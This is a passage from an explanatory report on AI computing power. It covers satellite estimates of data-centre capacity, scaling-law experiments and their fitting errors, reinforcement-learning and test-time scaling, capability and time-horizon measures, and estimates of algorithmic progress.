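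Cottier and Bye then had to work out which buildings were running. One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the moving fans left coloured ghost images because the satellite records each colour at a different moment. By August 2026, three of the four buildings had shown such signs.

The images cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 chips of an older model. Together these amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, or 3 to 13 percent across the interval.

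The gap in electrical power is smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the running buildings at 170 megawatts, or 18 percent of Colossus 2's IT power, so Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much power capacity per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2. Part of the difference comes from assuming that about a quarter of Horinger's racks are empty, and the rest comes from its less efficient chips.

One campus is a poor guide to China's total capacity. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites match or slightly exceed Horinger, which holds only about 11 percent of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold. Larger sites are also under construction. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus planned for up to 800 megawatts, whose builders finished the first 120 megawatts within a year.

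### Why the growth rates differ

Leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year, the world's stock of chips grew 3.3×, and the largest training runs grew about 5×. The stock of chips can grow faster than the leading supercomputers for years if owners spread their chips over more sites. At those rates, the largest cluster's share of the world's chips would fall by about a quarter every year.

The newer site records don't show such a fall. Colossus 1's 200,000 H100-equivalents were about 3 percent of all those sold by February 2025, and Colossus 2 had a similar share in mid-2026. But the faster growth of single sites may reflect the method of measurement more than real acceleration. Pilz and colleagues measured ten machines at a time, at 16-bit precision, and included all owners. When they counted only company-owned machines, at the fastest precision each supports, they found growth of 3.0× a year.

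Machine speed grew 3.0× a year, and because training runs also became longer, training compute could grow 4.2× a year. Reaching 5× a year would require developers to use a larger share of the machine or use it more efficiently, by a combined factor of about 1.2 each year. The gap between 4.2× and 5× could also be noise, because the 5× figure is uncertain.

From 2019 to 2025, the largest company machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, so developers had unused capacity to draw on. If runs reached their economic limit of about nine months, while training compute still grew 5× a year and the largest machine's speed grew 3.3× a year, this margin would last 5.5 years. It would last a little over three years if the machine's speed grew only 2.5× a year.

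A developer could then link several sites, but the world's stock of chips would set a limit. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could do about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year if they ran at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed. GPT-6 Astra's training took about 0.2 percent of that. If the compute used per training run grew 5× a year and the stock of chips grew 2.5×, one run would need the entire stock after about nine years. Growth would have to slow well before then, because developers also need chips to run experiments and serve users.

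The same arithmetic applies to companies. Epoch AI considers two developers that together hold 20 percent of the world's capacity and quadruple their own capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80 percent in five. This is close to the present situation. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that spending on computing grows about 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic.

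### A public machine and a private one

Summit led the TOP500 when Pilz and colleagues' series begins, and Colossus was the largest known AI cluster when it ends.

| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7 |
| Power | 13 megawatts | 300 megawatts | 23 |
| Hardware cost, 2025 dollars | $200 million | $7 billion | 35 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 58 |
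| Peak speed, 64-bit | 0.2 exaflops | 13 exaflops | 67 |

Most of the difference in speed came from higher spending. Colossus had only 1.7 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as Summit, despite six years of improvement in chips. However, public laboratories often get large discounts, and the cost of Colossus is an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three.

AI clusters and scientific supercomputers have since become more different. Colossus 2 has a 64-bit peak of about 4.5 exaflops, a third of Colossus's, because its GB300 chips can do very little 64-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, it is more than five times as fast as Colossus. LineShine, the current TOP500 leader, has 60 percent of Colossus 2's 64-bit peak and uses less than a twentieth of the power.

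The move to private ownership has made the record less exact, because it now relies on peak speeds calculated from estimated chip counts instead of measured TOP500 scores. Epoch AI's data on individual sites covered only 26 percent of the capacity sold by the end of 2025, even though it focuses on the largest sites.

The newer evidence is better in some ways because less of it depends on the owners' cooperation. Nvidia must report its revenue even if its customers don't want attention, and satellites can photograph a site without the owner's consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that such images could also help verify future international agreements on AI.

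Company accounts and overhead images don't show how heavily the chips are used or who uses them. For example, the owner of Colossus 1 agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site to Anthropic, but the site looked the same from above afterwards.

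## Controlled experiments on what training compute buys

New training runs usually combine more compute with better methods and data, so researchers can't use records of past runs to separate the effects. To isolate the effect of compute, they run scaling experiments, in which they train dozens or hundreds of models by the same method, vary only the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and fit a curve to the models' errors.

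The usual measure of error is the loss. A model is given text it has not seen, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69, and at 10 percent the loss would be 2.30. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next.

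When the training method is fixed, a lower loss must come from more parameters or more data, both of which take more compute. The experiments therefore show that more compute causes better prediction under the method tested. Better algorithms lower the loss reached at every level of compute.

### Two answers about size and data

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. A model's shape hardly mattered, since a 40-fold change in the ratio of width to depth moved the loss by only a few percent. Size, data and compute mattered a great deal. With compute C divided in the best way between size and data, the loss followed

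L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, which is a fall of 11 percent. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models. For a tenfold increase, their exponents call for a model 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text.

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind's Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each.

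Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually so that a run ends with fine adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured some losses partway through long runs, while the adjustments were still coarse. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this underestimated how well models could perform when trained on modest amounts of data, and they matched the schedule to the length of each run.

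Porian and colleagues tested this explanation in 2024 and found that the schedule accounted for little of the gap (cited in Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026, *Ambiguous Fits*). Their experiments pointed instead to compute counts in the 2020 work that left out the model's last layer, a learning rate that rose too slowly at the start of small models' runs, and settings that did not suit every model size.

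Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. One picked the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. Another fixed compute at nine levels, up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the model's size to find the minimum. The third fitted a formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. These two terms make up the reducible error.

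DeepMind tested the new split by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It was also 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, well beyond the fitted data. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. But Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text, so the new split may not explain all of the improvement.

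### An error in the fit

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

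The original fitting program averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the search for the best values stopped early, as the original team later confirmed. The same fault produced very narrow error margins. Justifying margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The correction did not overturn the main finding. The faulty formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods. The corrected formula gives about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. Some of the new values are still uncertain. For example, the standard error of B is 1,293.

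### Ten times the compute: a worked example

The corrected formula and the 6ND rule together show how far the reducible error falls when compute rises tenfold.

1. With compute fixed, a model that is 1 percent larger must train on about 1 percent less data. This cuts the size term by α percent and raises the data term by β percent. The best split is where the two changes cancel, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
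2. Combining this with C = 6ND gives a best size that grows as C^0.51 and a best amount of data that grows as C^0.49.
3. Both terms then shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is C^(−0.178).
4. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.178) = 0.66, a fall of 34 percent.

With the original faulty values, the fall would be 30 percent. The table starts from Chinchilla's compute.

| Training compute, FLOP | Best size, parameters | Best data, tokens | Reducible error | Total loss |
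|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10^23 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 5.76 × 10^24 | 235 billion | 4.1 trillion | 0.104 | 1.922 |
| 5.76 × 10^25 | 766 billion | 12.5 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by only 2.7 percent, because most of the loss is irreducible. Halving the reducible part takes 49 times the compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 49-fold increase takes about two years and five months.

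The two laws nearly agree on small models, despite the gap between Kaplan's 11 percent and the 2.7 percent figure. At a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, the corrected formula gives a fall of about 10 percent for a tenfold increase in compute. The laws diverge at larger scales because Kaplan's formula has no floor. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their trend would have to flatten eventually.

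The 20-to-1 ratio is best only for a fixed training budget, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Developers also pay to run their models, and smaller models cost less to run. By the corrected formula, a model half of Chinchilla's best size could reach the same loss with 2.5 times the data, which takes 26 percent more training compute. It would need half as much compute for each token it generates, so the savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2 trillion tokens. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues for training small models even longer when users generate several answers to each question.

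### How far the curve can be trusted

Different curves can fit the same experiments almost equally well but diverge beyond the range tested. The first curve below is the corrected formula at its best split. The second is an invented alternative with a lower floor and a slower decline.

| | Floor 1.817, exponent 0.178 | Floor 1.780, exponent 0.157 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 1/1,000 of Chinchilla's compute | 2.356 | 2.356 |
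| Loss at 1/32 | 2.108 | 2.115 |
| Loss at Chinchilla's compute | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| Compute needed for a loss of 1.85, relative to Chinchilla | 6,600× | 660× |

The curves stay within 0.3 percent of each other across a thousandfold range of compute, but the compute needed to reach 1.85 differs tenfold between them.

Mlodozeniec and Frei found this problem in four published sets of training runs. For each set, they looked for formulas that fitted the data at least as well as the one the standard method produced, and extended them to 300 times the largest run. The formulas' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Better fitting would narrow these ranges, because the standard method had not found the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible still gave estimates that differed by a factor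 of 75.

*Skaling* (2026) changes the formula so that the effects of model size and data depend on each other instead of simply adding together. On one large set of runs, this cut the error in predictions for larger models by two-thirds, but it barely improved the most distant predictions.

Forecasts that extrapolate over a smaller range of compute have been more accurate. In 2026 Marin, an open project that trains language models, published a predicted loss of 2.252 before starting a run of 10^23 FLOP. The finished model's loss was slightly lower, according to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026). Because the prediction was published in advance, nobody could adjust the curve to fit the result. The largest training runs of 2026 used over a thousand times as much compute as Chinchilla, so the 2022 data alone are a weak basis for predicting their exact loss.

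### When text runs short

Hoffmann and colleagues never repeated text during training, so their formula assumes that every token is new. If a developer had only 1.3 trillion tokens, the data term would stay at 0.077 however large the model became. An infinitely large model would have about half the reducible error of the 72-billion-parameter model in the worked example.

Real models could do worse than that, because a large model that sees a small dataset many times begins to memorise it. The formula can't represent this, since a larger N always lowers the loss it predicts. Kaplan and colleagues measured the penalty and found that it depended on N^0.74/D, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to avoid it.

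*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) converts reused text into an equivalent amount of fresh text, so its formula applies to developers who are short of data as well as those short of compute. A shortage of data is a practical concern because, at the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra, the best split by the corrected formula would require about 49 trillion tokens.

### From error to ability

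Loss is an average over every token, including many that require no special skill, so it can fall without the model improving at every task. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large text collection. It did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic, and its unprompted text was about as toxic as Gopher's. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), a study of 255 models, likewise found that scale did not help equally across academic subjects, regional varieties of English and questions about AI risk.

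Small improvements can also add up to a sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes 0.5 percent of such tasks. At 95 percent per step it finishes 8 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 61 percent. Researchers may be able to predict the loss accurately from a scaling law without knowing how reliable each step will be or which steps a job requires. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but most comparisons are between models that differ in method as well as compute.

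### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, extra compute pays for more attempts at practice tasks. The largest public experiment is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They measured its pass rate R, the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

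R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The pass rate starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling, A. The model has made half of its total gain when compute reaches C_mid, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one run, B was about 2. With that value, the model has made 80 percent of its gain at twice C_mid, 94 percent at four times and 99 percent at ten times, so more of the same training beyond that point adds almost nothing.

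In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted those from the next 50,000. They also found ways to raise the ceiling. In one comparison, using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, because small rounding differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them had been disrupting learning. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Many other choices mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

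Later experiments support the regular improvement more clearly than the ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and the two were almost identical over the fitted range. When they then nearly doubled the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and less so for programming and planning. Microsoft AI (2026) also reports steady gains against the logarithm of compute over thousands of training steps. A pass rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the line must eventually bend, but a short run can't show where.

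Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact. They pretrained small models on records of human games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models with a lower loss after pretraining solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. As the total compute budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5 to 32 percent for a 20-million-parameter model. The exact shares may not apply to large language models, but a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text also gained more from reinforcement learning after longer pretraining.

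Other tasks may not follow a simple law. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained programs to play two video games and predicted their performance with up to 100 times more compute. The predictions were accurate for Elo ratings, which are based on how often one player beats another, but not for average game scores. Ten times the compute added 224 to 241 Elo points, which on the usual scale means beating the weaker program about four times in five. In one of the games, the best model size sometimes shrank as compute grew, and the researchers argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment.

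### More computing for each answer

A finished model can also use more compute on each question, either by reasoning for longer or by trying several times. *CoScale-RL* (2026) mentions adding the word "Wait" to prolong a model's reasoning. Compute rises in proportion to the length of the answer, and a model with 8 billion parameters uses about 5 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer with 32,000 tokens of reasoning. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model learned more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. They changed the limit during training too, so the result does not isolate the benefit of longer reasoning in a finished model. Developers also try to limit the compute used for reasoning. Meta penalised its model Muse Spark for excessive reasoning during training, according to *Life After Llama*.

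If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Cheng and colleagues tested a model on a planning task where 3.8 percent of single attempts succeeded. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model solved 34 percent of the problems, because it had almost no chance on the rest. If every problem had been equally hard, it would almost certainly have solved them all.

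Reinforcement learning raised those figures to 9.9 percent for one attempt and 51 percent for 1,024 attempts. On mathematics, though, it more often improved single-attempt results while reducing the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. The trained model used fewer approaches per problem, 2.7 on average instead of 3.2, so it succeeded more often with familiar methods but had fewer alternatives when they failed. Shen and colleagues similarly found that, in chess, reinforcement learning improved single-attempt results but hardly changed how many puzzles their larger models solved within 16 attempts.

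Here, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. A user benefits only if something, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can pick out the correct attempt.

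## Observed links between computing power and performance

Scaling experiments vary compute while holding the method fixed, but in real systems both change together. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected decades of records from two games and three practical fields to see how closely performance followed computing power.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

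For each field, Thompson and colleagues plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line. The slope is the performance gain associated with a tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field and measure | Change with 10× the compute | Variation explained | Data points | Growth in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, Elo rating | 242 points higher | 88% | 31 | 38% |
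| Go programs, Elo rating | 246 points higher | 49% | 104 | 95% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts, average error | 0.33°F lower | 94% | 22 | 51% |
| Predicted protein structures, score out of 100 | 6.7 points higher | 87% | 5 | 145% |
| BP's offshore exploration wells, success rate | 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 | 70% |

The share of variation explained is 100 percent if every point lies on the line. For temperature forecasts four to seven days ahead, the slopes were similar and the share was 73 to 92 percent.

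In every field, steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. The average error of the US government's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Growth of 51 percent a year over those 45 years amounts to 8.1 tenfold increases in computing power. If each tenfold increase reduces the error by 0.33°F, the total reduction is 2.7°F, almost all of the 2.8°F improvement.

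Looking further ahead in chess or adding detail to a weather forecast multiplies the computation required. A chess program that considers 10 moves at each turn must evaluate 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead. Doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the compute. Forecasters also run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which can multiply the work by 50 to 100.

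For the games, the straight line also depends on the choice of unit, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so the 242 points gained with each tenfold increase in compute multiply the odds of winning by 10^(242/400), or about 4. Measured in odds, a chess program's strength grew roughly as compute to the power 0.6, so returns diminished much less than when measured in Elo points.

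### How much of the link is due to compute

Computers and methods both improved throughout these periods, so a line fitted to performance against compute also captures the effect of anything else that rose with compute. The 12 percent of variation in chess performance that compute leaves unexplained is therefore a poor measure of what better programs contributed. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him a few years later, needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Thompson and colleagues also measure chess computing in positions per second, which a more efficient program raises on the same hardware.

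The first of two checks in the paper's appendix compares changes between successive data points instead of levels, which removes the shared upward trend. In Go, a tenfold increase in compute was still associated with a gain of 209 Elo points, but the share of variation explained fell from 49 to 24 percent. In chess, the gain shrank to 93 points and was no longer statistically significant. Among the weather forecasts, only the three-day ones still showed a significant effect. The test is harsh because programmers can take years to make full use of a new machine. Its results therefore weaken the case for a large effect of compute but don't refute it.

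The second check is more telling because it holds the method fixed. Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers, used the same program to generate more candidate structures for each protein. Ten times the compute raised the score by 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, depending on the difficulty of the protein, compared with 6.7 points when methods also changed. (The paper's text gives gains of 3 to 8 percent, which do not match its regression table.)

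Thompson and colleagues argue that the link is causal because engineers can test it. US forecasters, for example, can let a model run for two hours instead of one to see whether a faster computer would help. They also note that organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines. This is good evidence that more computing power improves performance, but it doesn't establish that computing power accounts for the whole slope of the observed relationship.

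The oil result is the least reliable. Thompson and colleagues estimate that drilling became harder by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out, while BP's growing compute offset about 10 points a year. Two large effects that both change steadily over time are difficult to separate. They also planned to study three other oil companies but dropped them because the data were too sparse or unreliable.

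### AlphaFold and neural weather models

Of about 200 papers on protein structure, only five gave enough information to estimate the compute used. Two describe AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's neural networks that learned from known protein structures. Both networks lie close to the fitted line partly because their results were used to fit it.

Compute rose about 29,000-fold over the period, which corresponds to a gain of 30 points on the fitted line. At Rosetta@home's rate, the same increase would have added only 1 to 4 points. Most of the progress therefore depended on new methods, but compute still mattered because the neural networks could use much more of it effectively than the older program could.

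The weather records end in 2017, before neural networks became competitive. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. It was more accurate than the leading European physics-based model, which runs on a supercomputer, on about 90 percent of the measures tested. If compute is measured per forecast, GraphCast is far from the trend line. But much of the computing was done before any forecast was made. Training took weeks on dozens of chips and used decades of past weather data that a physics-based model had reconstructed on supercomputers.

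### Capability indices

No single test can measure everything a general AI model does, so researchers combine tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assigns a difficulty to each benchmark and a capability to each model, using the values that best fit the known scores. Models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI score of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

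*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses Epoch AI's work to estimate that multiplying training compute by g adds 6.5 × ln g points to the index. By this estimate, ten times the compute adds about 15 points, and a year of fivefold growth adds about 10.5. Capability on this scale rises with the logarithm of compute, as performance does in Thompson and colleagues' five fields.

Individual models can fall far from that line. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference. If those scores are on the ECI scale, the 22 points match the gain from a 30-fold increase in training compute. GPT-5 likewise improved on GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run.

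Progress in pretraining has recently sped up too. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Growth in the largest known training runs did not speed up nearly as much, so better methods or data probably explain much of the change. Because the test uses only code, adding more code to the training data could also have lowered the loss without improving the models as much at other things.

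### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. Skilled people first complete a set of mostly software tasks while METR records their times. A model then attempts each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

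A model with a 27-hour horizon cannot be relied on to complete 27-hour tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon, which implies a k of about 0.86. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours and 90 percent of the time on tasks of about 2 hours.

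The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3× growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 10× growth a year. By then, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Correcting one mistake in METR's curve fitting also lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent,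 according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026).

Progress on these tasks may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimated time horizons at 80 percent success with what OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. The estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, although Naam derived them from ECI scores instead of METR's tests of those models.

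### Why horizons can grow faster than compute

Horizons have recently grown 10× a year, while the training compute of top language models has grown about 5× a year. The difference does not show that compute has become less important.

One reason is that a horizon is very sensitive to small changes in reliability. Suppose a model makes, on average, one fatal mistake in every 10 hours' worth of human work. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is e^(−t/10), which falls to one half at 6.9 hours. If the model makes half as many mistakes, its horizon doubles. Under this relationship, mistakes could fall faster than compute rises. If horizons grew as compute to the power 1.43, a fivefold increase in compute would increase them tenfold, even without better methods.

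Training totals may also understate growth in the compute that matters most for these tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending. Until then, compute for reinforcement learning can grow much faster than the total. If its share rose from 1 to 30 percent in two years while total compute grew 5× a year, reinforcement learning compute would grow 750-fold and the total 25-fold.

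Better methods can also speed up horizon growth without reducing the value of compute. If methods become three times as efficient in a year and compute grows fivefold, the combined effect is that of a 15-fold increase in compute. To show that compute matters less than it did, researchers would have to find that a tenfold increase in compute, with the same method, lengthens horizons by a smaller factor than before.

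### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a saving in compute. If reaching a certain score takes 10^25 FLOP with one year's methods and 2.5 × 10^24 with the next year's, efficiency has improved fourfold. Researchers multiply the actual compute by the efficiency gain to get effective compute.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Researchers can choose a score, find the least compute used to reach it at each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. Or they can fit a formula that relates performance to compute and release date across models. Both methods need training compute figures, which developers often don't publish, and both usually cover few models.

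In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They used a scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8 to 9 months, so efficiency grew 2.5 to 2.8× a year. The transformer, which nearly all language models have used since its introduction in 2017, improved performance as much as a 3- to 46-fold increase in compute would have.

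Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes 60 to 95 percent of performance gains to compute and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. The effect of a new algorithm can depend on how much compute is already in use, so the paper uses Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The ranges are wide partly because dozens of plausible formulas gave different answers.

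The first of those Epoch AI articles discusses a more fundamental objection from the economist Parker Whitfill. The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the formula can attribute gains from one factor to the other. Progress might then be up to nine times slower than one of the estimates.

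### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for total algorithmic progress by measuring the gains from individual improvements. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the transformer, gave a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design. Ho and colleagues' rate implied a 22,000-fold gain.

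Larger models explained much of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. LSTMs, the leading design before 2017, read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary, while transformers compare the tokens directly. The transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew.

The effect of such a difference follows from two power laws. Suppose the old method's reducible loss falls as C^(−p) and the new method's as C^(−q), with q larger than p. To match the old method at compute C, the new one needs compute proportional to C^(p/q). The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two:

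efficiency gain ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

Because p and q differ, the gain grows as developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers' measured advantage over LSTMs grows 63 percent a year when compute grows 4.1× a year. That implies the gain scales with compute to the power of about 0.35, so ten times the compute more than doubles it.

At the compute typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate the following gains over an LSTM.

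| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| Better balance of model size and data, following Hoffmann and colleagues | 3.7× |
| Other improvements, which help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| All together | 3,360× |

The first two rows account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At small scales, the total was less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for untested changes such as better data.

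In these results, the rate of progress also depends on the model used for comparison. A transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token is about twice as efficient as an ordinary one. A series of ever larger models of this kind shows no progress beyond that doubling when compared with ordinary transformers, but exponential progress when compared with LSTMs.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, so a modest error in either slope would change the total greatly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have spent far less time learning how to scale LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap.

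They did not experiment with training data, which may be the largest source of gains at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of data may help large models less, since they have the capacity to learn from poorer text. They also argue that research on model design mainly solved the problems that had stopped developers from using more compute, a benefit that a test at fixed compute can't measure.

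### The newest estimates

Recent estimates for leading models are mostly higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues that found about 6× a year. In the Epoch AI article that describes the two methods, Anson Ho's best guess is 10× a year, including post-training. Published estimates for pretraining alone range from 1.1× to 300×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures below.

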